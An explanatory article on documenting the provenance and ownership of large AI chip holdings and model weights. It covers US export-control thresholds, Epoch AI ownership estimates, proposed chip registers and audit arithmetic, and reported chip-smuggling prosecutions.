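# Provenance and ownership requirements for large AI compute and model-weight holdings

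## What counts as a large compute holding, and why its origin and owner matter

Provenance and ownership rules for AI compute require anyone who holds a large amount of AI computing hardware, or the files that make up a powerful AI model, to document where the asset came from and who owns and controls it. Some of these rules are in force, but many are only proposals. The subject also includes what a state may do when a holder cannot document this, from refusing an export licence to taking the asset away.

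In AI, "compute" means the computing power used to train or run models, and also the hardware that supplies it. That hardware is mainly AI chips such as Nvidia's H100, which are processors that firms build or use for large-scale AI work. Developers of leading models need thousands of these chips at once, joined by fast connections into a cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a study of how governments could use chips to oversee AI, defines a cluster as any amount of compute that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. Communication over distance reduces efficiency, so clusters are usually housed in large data centres, which supply the power, cooling and network links.

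Many users of AI chips rent them instead of buying them. Cloud companies own the chips and rent out access over the internet, by the hour or under contracts that run for years, to customers who may be on another continent. A customer who trains a model gets a set of model weights, the numbers that the model learned, stored as files. Anyone who has the files and enough chips can run the model.

### Where "large" begins

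US export controls measure a chip's power by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation

TPP multiplies speed by bit length to adjust for the fact that a chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, gives the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Each H100 therefore has 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP. A cluster's computing power is the sum of its chips' TPP.

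The law has no general definition of a large compute holding, but one threshold now has legal force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, put a rule on remote access to advanced chips into effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance) to companies headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, is headquartered in one of these places.

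At 15,832 per H100, the threshold of twelve million equals about 758 H100s, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports, citing TechCrunch. This is small by industry standards. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates puts the power draw of an H100, including its share of the surrounding server equipment, at 1,472 watts, so the threshold corresponds to a little over one megawatt. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, well over a thousand times as much. A threshold meant to catch only the training of leading models would have to be far higher, and Sastry and colleagues, who partly share that aim, recommend excluding small-scale compute from governance altogether.

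### Four parties in one building

Provenance is the documented history of an asset, from its creation through each change of hands. Attribution means establishing which person or organisation owns, controls or uses it now. Either can be known without the other. A chip may be fully documented from the factory to a cloud company's rack while the customer using it remains unidentified. There are also clusters whose owner is well known, although no one can show how the chips got there.

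Large compute holdings can be hard to attribute because different parties may own, operate and use the same data centre. The AI developer xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, operates the Colossus 2 data centre in the Memphis, Tennessee, area. xAI shares ownership of the site with outside investors, but Epoch AI attributes all of it to xAI for simplicity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 Anthropic, a rival developer, agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of its older neighbour, Colossus 1, which lets Anthropic decide what the rented machines compute.

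A fourth party could be the tenant's ultimate owner. Suppose the same building stood in Malaysia and the tenant were a Singapore company owned, through two holding companies, by a group in Beijing. The rental contract would name the Singapore company, but the party that mattered under the November 2026 rule would be the group in Beijing, which would not appear in the building's records unless someone had asked who owned the tenant. A lender could have a fifth claim, since data centres and clusters can serve as collateral for debt, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on its ownership data.

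### Who owns the world's AI chips

The most detailed public data on who owns AI chips are estimates rather than records from any register. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) presents a dataset that estimates how many of the leading AI chips sold since 2022 each owner holds. It measures holdings in H100-equivalents, counting each chip as its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of an H100. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents.

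| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | about 25% |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | roughly 10% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | about 7 million | about 35% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | about 1 million | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | about 0.85 million | about 4% |
| xAI | about 0.55 million | about 3% |
| Everyone else | about 3.4 million | about 17% |

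The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle combined and for "everyone else" are rough because they come from subtracting Epoch AI's rounded numbers. There is still little doubt that holdings are concentrated at the top. Epoch AI calculates that the five big American companies' share rose from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025.

Epoch AI estimates the total number of chips from the sellers' revenue and average prices. Nvidia, the largest seller, has repeatedly told investors that its four or five biggest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that revenue by customer, then checks the result against the capital spending each customer reports. For 2025, it estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta 13%, Amazon and Google 9% each, and Oracle 7 to 8%.

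Big customers also get discounts, so each dollar they spend buys more chips. Epoch AI corrects for this by multiplying their chip count by (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*), where *h* is their share of the market and *d* is their discount. With *h* at one half and *d* between 5% and 10%, this raises the count by 3% to 6%.

Epoch AI estimates the smaller owners' chip counts from their power capacity. CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies that specialise in AI, disclosed its chip count and power capacity in a stock-market filing. It added 290 megawatts and 197,000 chips in 2024, which gives the 1,472 watts per chip quoted above. Epoch AI uses that figure, and others for newer chips, to convert later announcements of megawatts into chip counts. It attributes all of Google's own processors to Google and all of Huawei's to China.

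Epoch AI's estimates are careful and good enough to rank the largest owners, but they are not adequate evidence about any particular chip. Sellers book revenue when hardware reaches their immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers, and their accounts don't show who receives it after that. Epoch AI says it assigns ownership informally, without strict legal or financial criteria, and it doesn't track which country the chips are in.

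The dataset is weakest on the remaining owners, who hold roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute. It describes them only in general terms, as dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects backed by non-US governments, firms that run their own machines, and research laboratories. Smuggled chips probably passed through this group too. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US controls, most of them apparently through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. The upper figure is nearly half the total in the table's last row. Even the middle of the range exceeds the roughly 400,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia hardware that Chinese customers have officially bought since 2022. A documentation requirement that applied only to the five largest owners would cover most of the world's compute but probably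 miss most of the chips with a doubtful history.

Ownership is also a poor guide to who is using the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on, yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million. A list of owners would show these two leading AI developers as holding very few chips. A "compute holding" therefore has to mean all the chips that a person or organisation owns, operates or rents, even though this counts some chips more than once.

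### What the records would be for

The oldest of the three purposes is export control. Since 2022 BIS has restricted sales of advanced chips to China and other embargoed countries, and to companies from those countries wherever they operate. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains guidance from that year confirming that the restrictions depend on the ultimate parent, even when the buyer is a subsidiary in a friendly country. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes how Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, so long as they didn't take delivery of them. The November 2026 rule is meant to stop this. Under the rule, an exporter should keep records of the foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone from an embargoed country owns or controls them,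 directly or indirectly, to show that it had no knowledge of a forbidden use. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, the exporter must resolve that red flag before shipping.

Export control requires provenance records to show whether a chip left the permitted channel, and attribution records to show who benefits from a chip that never moved.

A second group of arguments concerns the training of powerful models. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in one cluster and a great deal of electricity, so a government that knows who has such clusters knows roughly who could be training such a model. Sastry and colleagues call this "visibility". The measures they discuss include an international chip register and reports on training runs from cloud providers and developers. They warn that such records could expose personal data and commercial secrets and could concentrate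 power in whoever keeps them. They also note that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, and that some narrow but dangerous models need little compute. The co-authors disagree among themselves about which measures are desirable.

According to Epoch AI's figures, the five developers with the most AI compute probably used less than half of the world's working supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, smaller models and scientific work. A large holding is therefore a reason to ask what the chips are doing, but it is little evidence on its own that someone is training a frontier model.

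The third purpose is to establish who is responsible for harm. When an AI system defrauds someone or breaks into a network, the victim sees what the system did and perhaps an internet address. The address leads to a cloud company, which may know its customer, but that customer may be reselling capacity to someone else. Provenance hardly matters here, because a legally bought chip can still run a harmful system. The person to find is whoever started the system, who often neither owns nor operates the hardware.

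The US chip rules serve only the first of these purposes. The November 2026 rule covers who gets the compute and says almost nothing about what they do with it, apart from an exclusion for compute that serves only commercial recommender systems. It does not apply to an American company that trains a model of any size on its own chips at home. Some of the records would still be useful for the other purposes, since a data centre that has traced its tenants' ownership for an exporter has done part of the work that a regulator or a court would want. But the duty covers foreign data centres and is meant to identify one kind of owner. It was not designed for tracing cyberattacks to the people responsible.

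### A chip and a file are different kinds of property

Documentation requirements work best for things that can't be duplicated. A chip is in one place at a time, so an inspector can count it, and seizing it deprives the holder of it. Sastry and colleagues argue for governing AI through hardware because large clusters can be detected, their power can be measured, and a chip's owner can exclude others from using it. A small number of companies also dominate the key steps of chip production, so a chain of records could begin with a few known companies.

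Weights have almost none of this. Economists call them non-rivalrous because one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and the owner may never notice. A court that seizes a drive with stolen weights on it can't know whether other copies exist. The file also doesn't record its own history. A licensed copy and a stolen one can be identical bit for bit, and only something outside the file, such as a contract or an access log, can distinguish them. US law has recently widened the difference in how it treats weights and chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included an export control on the weights of advanced models, which the government never enforced. BIS removed that control in November 2026 but kept targeted controls on chips.

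Still, the contrast between chips and weights is less clear in practice. Remote rental makes a chip a little like a file, because people in another country can use it without moving it. And weights are of little use without hardware to run them, so a record of who rents large clusters also narrows the search for whoever is running a large stolen model.

The difference between chips and model weights matters most for the strongest tool considered here, the unexplained wealth order, which is a court order requiring a person to explain how they obtained an asset. Proposals or rules exist for most related measures, including chip registers, customer checks and ownership tracing. No detailed proposal to apply an unexplained wealth order to AI chips or model weights had come to light as of early December 2026, though that is only weak evidence that none exists. The argument for doing so therefore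 relies on an analogy with the assets these orders already cover. A rack of chips fits that analogy much better than a file of model weights does, because the rack has a price, a location and a chain of sale.

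## Registers of chips and large clusters

A chip register is a central record of individual AI chips, their owners and, in some designs, their locations. An inspector who found a chip could look up who should have it, and an investigator who suspected a company could look up what else it held. The detailed designs are proposals, written mostly by researchers who want stronger export controls or a treaty on AI development. The United States has tried a cruder kind of record, a list of large clusters, which it required owners to report for a little under fifteen months, until January 2025.

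### A chip's life in the register

The record begins at manufacture, when each chip receives a unique identifier. A printed serial number is cheap, but a smuggler can copy it onto a different chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer an identifier that officials can authenticate, such as a secret cryptographic key stored inside the chip. The register would hold a matching public key. To check a chip, an official would send it a random number, which only the chip with the right secret key could sign correctly. Nvidia's H100 already contains a key of this kind, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would survive an attack by a capable state with physical access to the chip.

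Another candidate is a physical unclonable function, a circuit that turns tiny accidental differences between chips into a fingerprint. Sastry and colleagues call this a preliminary idea and say the cheapest way to add an identifier without harming the chip is an open question. A register could still start with serial numbers, which would catch careless owners, and later adopt a stronger identifier that would also catch skilled forgers.

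Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, would start the record before the chips are finished. Fabrication plants, or fabs, make chips on silicon wafers, which other firms then cut up and package. Each firm would pass the goods on by secure transport, and the most recent holder would be responsible for any that went missing, so every firm would have a reason to count a delivery before accepting it. Shavit also wants governments to monitor the fabs' production lines, which is practical because fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make suitable chips in 2023. This would give officials an independent total to check the register against. If the fabs made a million chips and owners had registered 990,000, officials would know that 10,000 were missing from the register even if nobody had reported a loss.

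The chip's maker enters the buyer's name in the register at the first sale, but that buyer is often a server assembler. The register becomes useful only when the chip reaches the organisation that will install it, which is when Shavit would link the chip's identifier to an owner.

Later sales are harder to record because the maker is no longer involved. Sastry and colleagues suggest that producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer to a ledger, which auditors could use to find diverted chips and decide who is liable. But if only the seller reports, a dishonest seller can name a buyer that never ordered anything. Requiring both parties to confirm the transfer prevents this. For example, the seller lists the identifiers of 64 chips it shipped, the buyer lists the identifiers of the chips that arrived, and the register changes the owner only if the lists match. The seller remains responsible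 for all 64 chips until then.

The closest published version of this rule is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would gather AI chips into declared, monitored facilities. Countries would give the treaty's technical body at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, including domestic ones. When chips crossed a border, the sending and receiving countries would both coordinate with that body on the route, custody and receipt. Two weeks' notice is reasonable for moving a whole cluster but not for moving one broken chip. Confirmation from both sides also doesn't help when the buyer and seller are working together. For example, a shell company in Malaysia could truthfully confirm a delivery that it plans to send on to Shenzhen.

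A chip can also move without changing owners. If a cloud company shipped its own servers from Texas to Johor, a register that recorded only owners would show no change, although the move could matter more for export control than a sale. Scher and Thiergart therefore want each chip's location recorded as well as its owner. Once a location is recorded, location signals and inspections can check it.

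Repairs would probably generate more entries than sales do. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a 2023 proposal by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that about 5% of data-centre AI chips fail each year. The evidence for that estimate is thin. A manufacturer's specification implied less than 1%, while a study of one supercomputer found 28%. At 5%, the owner of 100,000 chips would remove about 5,000 a year. Recording every repair as a sale would create a lot of paperwork, but leaving repairs out of the register would let an owner claim that any missing chip was being repaired. A workable compromise would be to log a repair as temporary custody with a return date, and to enter the replacement chip under its own identifier.

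Retirement is the easiest step to abuse, because nobody looks for a chip once its owner has reported it destroyed. The CNAS proposal requires owners to report destruction and loss, and Shavit adds that governments should investigate if one owner loses a large number of chips or destroys them beyond recognition. A recycler's certificate listing each identifier would make a false report harder, though the recycler could collude with the owner. The register should treat a second-hand sale like any other transfer, not as a retirement.

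### Who would keep the record

The designs differ mainly in who would run the register, which depends on what each register is for. The CNAS register would belong to BIS, whose basic problem is that it can't reliably know where exported chips are supposed to be. BIS would collect the data as a condition of an export licence that it would normally grant. It already had a similar rule requiring exporters of certain high-performance computers to report after shipment. Foreign governments would not have to agree, so this design is probably the quickest to start.

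A register of exports would also leave out most American holdings, because it would not record chips sold within the country. Fist and Grunewald cite a press report that Nvidia would ship about 550,000 H100s in 2023, mainly to firms in the United States. Leaving out domestic chips is reasonable if the aim is to catch smugglers abroad, but a government that wanted to know who could train a frontier model would need to register them too.

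Shavit instead wants to let governments check whether rivals are obeying rules on training large models. A register run by one of the rivals would be useless for that, so an international consortium of governments would keep the list. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also proposes an international arrangement, a "Secure Chips Agreement" between states. It would start with identifiers and a register for the most advanced chips, then add custody records with random audits, and then security features built into the chips.

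*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an international mechanism that could halt large training runs. Chipmakers would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales to a supply registry, and a separate custody registry would record each finished chip's owners, locations and declared use. Recording declared use makes this the most intrusive of the designs. A chip may change owners once in five years, but its use can change every hour, especially when a cloud company rents it out. A broad entry such as "research" or "commercial services" would stay accurate for longer but give officials very little information.

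| Design | Who would run it | Which chips it covers | Its authors' view of feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | A consortium of governments | Advanced AI chips, followed from the fab; individual buyers could be exempt | A natural extension of existing export-control tracking |
| CNAS | BIS | Export-controlled chips sold abroad | A pilot could cost less than $1 million |
| Sastry and colleagues | An international effort, with no body specified | New cutting-edge chips meant for AI supercomputers | Possible, but the identifier is unsolved |
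| Scher and Thiergart | A central regulator | Chips that meet the US export-control criteria | High; under a year with strong political will |
| Belfield | States that join a chip agreement | State-of-the-art AI chips | Companies are fully able to report transfers |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | A new international technical body | High-performance AI chips, from manufacture | Feasible, with considerable logistics |

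In Scher and Thiergart's rating, "high" means that they know of no major technical obstacle, and "under a year" assumes political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call these assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their ratings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering review of twenty mechanisms, similarly rates chip registers as "near-term", which means that they need engineering work but no fundamental research. A database with several million rows is ordinary by commercial standards. The difficulty is giving someone the legal power to demand the entries, in enough countries that chips can't simply be moved elsewhere.

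The direct cost to government is small. Fist and Grunewald estimate that a full programme would cost $10–12 million a year, about 5% of BIS's 2023 budget, mostly for staff in 30 offices to inspect chips. This estimate excludes the time owners would spend on reports. Belfield and Shavit both expect that burden to be manageable because the main buyers are large companies that already keep track of their equipment. This is plausible for a company with 100,000 chips, but less so for a university department with 40.

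Companies have a better objection, which is that an up-to-date register could expose commercial secrets. It would show how many chips each developer was buying, and a competitor could use that to guess the size of that developer's next model. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator's file of training-compute reports would be a uniquely attractive target for spies. A chip register would contain less, since it would list hardware but not how developers train on it, but it would still be worth stealing. Arms control offers a precedent for restricting access. The draft treaty on superintelligence points to START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, under which the two sides exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement. Access to a chip register could also be restricted, so that an official could check one identifier without seeing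 the whole file.

Ordinary thieves would want the location data. Fist and Grunewald price a controlled chip at $40,000, so a room with 64 of them would hold about $2.5 million in chips. A leaked register would add little risk for the largest data centres, which are hard to hide and have guards, but smaller owners would be more exposed. But a register can also make a stolen chip harder to sell. If anyone could enter a chip's identifier and learn whether its owner had reported it stolen, an honest buyer would have no excuse for skipping the check. The service would not have to reveal the chip's owner or past locations.

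Sastry and colleagues also ask how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse a register. They note that governments already record people's movements across borders and many of their larger payments. They suggest registering only chips, or quantities of chips, that few private individuals own. Shavit would exempt individuals as long as they account for a small share of all chips. The CNAS proposal would exempt purchases of eight chips or fewer on a similar condition.

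A per-purchase exemption is easy to exploit. A hundred orders of eight chips make 800, more than the roughly 758 H100s that equal the threshold in the November 2026 rule. A ban on splitting orders helps only if the seller can tell that the hundred buyers are the same person. The exemption should therefore depend on an owner's total holdings, and a regulator can apply it only after tracing who owns the buyers.

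### The stock check

A register lets an auditor compare what an owner should have with what is there. The calculation covers a fixed period, such as a quarter:

unaccounted = opening stock + received − transferred − retired − counted

Suppose that a cloud company starts the quarter with 10,000 chips. It receives 2,000, transfers 1,500 to other owners and retires 100. It should then have 10,400. The auditor counts 10,150:

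10,000 + 2,000 − 1,500 − 100 − 10,150 = 250

The 250 unaccounted chips are 2.4% of the expected 10,400. At $40,000 each they would be worth $10 million.

If an auditor counts fewer chips than the company's books list, a thief may have taken the missing ones, but there are more ordinary explanations. The company may have entered a delivery that was still in customs on the day of the count, or the auditor may have missed a storeroom of spares. Repairs could also account for the whole gap. At an annual failure rate of 5%, a company with 10,000 chips removes about 250 in six months. If its staff enter each replacement as "received" but forget to enter the failed chip as sent back, the books will overstate the stock by about 250 chips after six months.

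Identifiers let the auditor tell these cases apart. With a list instead of a total, the auditor can name the 250 chips and ask for evidence of where each one went, such as a customs form, a repair receipt or a location in a storeroom. The list also exposes errors that cancel out in the totals. A gap of 250 might conceal 400 missing chips and 150 that the company holds but never registered, which would also need explaining. Checking identifiers would also reveal whether someone had replaced working chips with dead ones from another source, which a count would miss.

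A gap between the register and a count of the chips justifies a request for an explanation and a second count. It becomes evidence of diversion when the company can't account for particular chips after it has had time to look, or when gaps recur. A company that lost 250 chips every quarter for two years would have lost 2,000, though each quarterly report would have looked like a minor clerical problem.

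Ansari compares chip registers to nuclear material accounting, which uses the same arithmetic. The operator of a nuclear plant adds receipts to the opening stock, subtracts removals, and compares the result with a physical inventory. The difference is officially called "material unaccounted for". In plants that process powders and liquids, measurements are never exact, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency expect some difference and check whether measurement error can explain it. Sealed fuel assemblies have serial numbers and can be counted individually, so for them the difference should be zero.

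Chips are like the fuel assemblies in that a count of them has no measurement error, only mistakes that someone can find and correct. A regulator therefore has no reason to tolerate a standing loss of 2.4%. A percentage would also be a poor tolerance because it lets larger owners lose more chips. On Epoch AI's estimate of Meta's holdings, 2.4% would be the equivalent of about 55,000 H100s.

The nuclear comparison fails in two ways. First, the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which someone could make a bomb, but there is no such figure for chips. A missing group of 250 is far too small to train a frontier model but could run a stolen one. Second, uranium and plutonium are radioactive, which helps searchers find them. Scher and Thiergart point out that a lost AI chip has few distinctive physical features and looks from a distance like any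 other computer part. Careful records are, if anything, more important for chips, because missing chips are less likely to be recovered.

### Chips sold before the register opened

A register that starts with newly made chips would initially omit a large existing stock. Millions of AI chips were already in use when Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, and they knew of no central effort to track them. They consider new chips easier to track because so few plants make them. Registering existing chips would depend on what owners chose to declare, supplemented by intelligence work and whistleblowers.

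Registers may miss many chips because smuggled chips leave legal trade before anyone can register them. In 2023, Fist and Grunewald guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or at most a few thousand, would reach China that year. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) puts their estimate for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. Even the low end matches the 10,000 chips that their earlier paper had treated as large-scale smuggling.

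A government could set a date by which every owner must declare the chips it holds. Many would do so without trouble. Others would have bought second-hand equipment honestly but kept poor records, and an owner of smuggled chips might try to pass them off as old stock. Manufacturers' sales records would help the government check these declarations. If Nvidia sold a chip to a server assembler in Taiwan in 2023 and a company in Jakarta declared it in 2027, the government would know the first buyer and the current owner, and could reasonably ask the company to account for the sales in between.

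Until such a deadline had passed, a chip's absence from the register would prove very little, because most unregistered chips would just be old. The problem would shrink over time as new chips made up a growing share of the world's computing power. Scher and Thiergart expect new chip models to take more than a year to dominate the total, while Ansari cites an estimate of four years for new hardware to spread widely enough. Old chips would still work after that, and a buyer who wanted to avoid detection would have good reason to prefer them.

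### Registering clusters instead of chips

Listing large sites requires far fewer entries than listing chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a regulator might register every data centre that draws more than one megawatt, which they equate to about 1,000 H100s. They would include centres without AI chips, because an owner could install some later. The register would cover thousands or tens of thousands of sites worldwide, compared with millions of chips. However, a list of sites can't show whether 250 chips have left one of them.

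The United States tried a duty of this kind at a much higher threshold. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI, in October 2023. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. Owners had to report that the cluster existed, where it was and how much total computing power it had. Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to machines in a single data centre that met both of these conditions:

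- a theoretical maximum of more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training
- network connections of more than 100 gigabits per second

The first condition corresponds to about 50,500 H100s at the chip's peak speed for 8-bit operations, or about 101,000 at its peak 16-bit speed. The order did not specify the bit length, so an owner with 70,000 H100s could have argued either that they met the condition or that they did not. The network condition separated a cluster built to work as one machine from a building full of unconnected servers.

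| Rule or proposal | Threshold | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption in the CNAS proposal | up to 8 chips per purchase | 8 |
| November 2026 rule | 12,000,000 TPP provided to companies from embargoed countries | 758 |
| Data-centre register suggested by Scher and Thiergart | 1 megawatt | 1,000 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁰ operations per second | 50,500 |

Scher and Thiergart thought that the order's threshold was probably too high for tracking compute effectively, and they wanted inspections to check the reports. The right threshold depends on the purpose of the list. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a training run that needed 50,500 H100s in October 2023 would need fewer than 2,000 three years later. A threshold meant to catch every model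 above a fixed level of danger would have to fall just as quickly. But the most capable model will probably still come from one of the largest clusters, so a government interested only in the most capable models could keep the threshold high or even raise it. Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal relies on limits for training compute, which an expert panel would revise regularly.

Developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites, so a threshold that applies to each building separately can miss a large holding that its owner has split into small ones.

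BIS proposed a permanent version of the duty in September 2024. Companies would have reported every quarter on large clusters and large training runs, including those they planned for the following six months. The proposal kept the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second but raised the network condition to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some clusters with slower networks. BIS had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

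Ansari concludes from this episode that reporting duties based on compute are practical to administer, though nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company wanted to deceive the government. Even the conclusion about practicality is a little generous, because the duty lasted less than fifteen months and reached only the owners of very large clusters, who are few and easy to find. The episode is weak evidence about how well a register would work for the dozens of smaller cloud companies through which smuggled chips seem to pass.

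### What owners must report now

As of early December 2026, no federal replacement for the American duty was known, and Congress was still negotiating further legislation on chips. The November 2026 rule is the closest equivalent in force, but it does not cover clusters in the United States, and its records remain scattered among individual exporters.

The AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities. The company that provides such a model must notify the European Commission and assess the model's risks, but the owner of the hardware has no duty under this provision unless it is also the provider. A cluster at the limit in Executive Order 14110 could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours at its theoretical maximum, while 758 H100s would take about 77 days. Both would take much longer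 in practice, since no cluster runs at its maximum the whole time. A developer might therefore have to notify the Commission about a model trained on a cluster much too small to have been reported under the American order.

The EU also has a record of large data centres, which it created for energy policy. In 2024 it began collecting yearly reports from data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the power each chip needs, 500 kilowatts can run about 340 H100s, so this threshold is lower than any proposed for clusters. The reports cover matters such as energy and water use and don't trace individual chips, but they could give a chip regulator a starting list of buildings.

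China requires providers of certain recommendation algorithms and generative AI services to file details with its internet regulator. As in the EU, the duty applies to the service provider, and a filing about a chatbot need not identify the owner of the chips that run it. It is unclear whether the Chinese authorities also keep a central inventory of AI chips. If they do, they have reason to hide it from foreign governments, because a complete list would show how many restricted American chips had reached the country.

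## Checking that the hardware exists and is where the records say

A register lists what owners report, and smugglers will report false information. American criminal cases are the best public evidence of what these false reports look like. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. Many of the charges remain allegations, and the cases cover only smugglers who attracted attention.

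### The smuggling cases

An investigation called Operation Gatekeeper produced one of the clearest convictions. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's December 2025 press release, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the chips.

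Hsu hid both the product and the destination. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that his shipping papers listed H100 and H200 chips as "adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers". The buyer, Hao Global, had done no business for ten years when it began ordering chips from a North Carolina supplier in October 2024. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* describes its premises as a vacant office suite with a fake address. A supplier that had visited the office or asked for the company's accounts would have had good reason to refuse the order.

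Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025. In May an undercover agent watched workers in a New Jersey warehouse replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, and agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day. In December 2025 prosecutors announced charges, which were still allegations, against two other men over these related shipments. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million of Hsu's chips reached China, and say they kept roughly another $100 million, about two-thirds of the total by value, from leaving the country.

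The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, a Californian company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, one of its founders; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and falsely presented itself as their end user. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went on to China in a few weeks of spring 2025 alone.

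As the buyer's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff held up shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. The defendants allegedly responded with false leases, to show that the buyer had enough data-centre space, and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors say that the inspectors saw non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. The broadcaster KEYT reports the allegation that one auditor did not attend and was instead enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for, while Sun sent him photographs and videos of the replicas.

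Some of the same replicas were allegedly displayed again in December 2025 for a Commerce Department inspector, this time with serial-number labels that Sun and another broker had attached. Surveillance cameras recorded the two men attaching them. The replicas would have passed a check that relied on printed serial numbers, because an inspector could have matched every label to the list.

Sun pleaded guilty in autumn 2026 to four counts, which The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang remains at large, so no court has tested the case against either of them. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says the men deceived it.

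Company-1's identity is less certain. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the company is OBON, a Bangkok firm linked to Thailand's national AI programme, and that the Chinese technology group Alibaba was among the final customers, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. OBON's chief executive denied any involvement, according to HeadTopics' *Thai-based OBON Corp. Suspected of Smuggling Super Micro Servers to China*. Alibaba said it had no business ties with OBON or Super Micro and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres.

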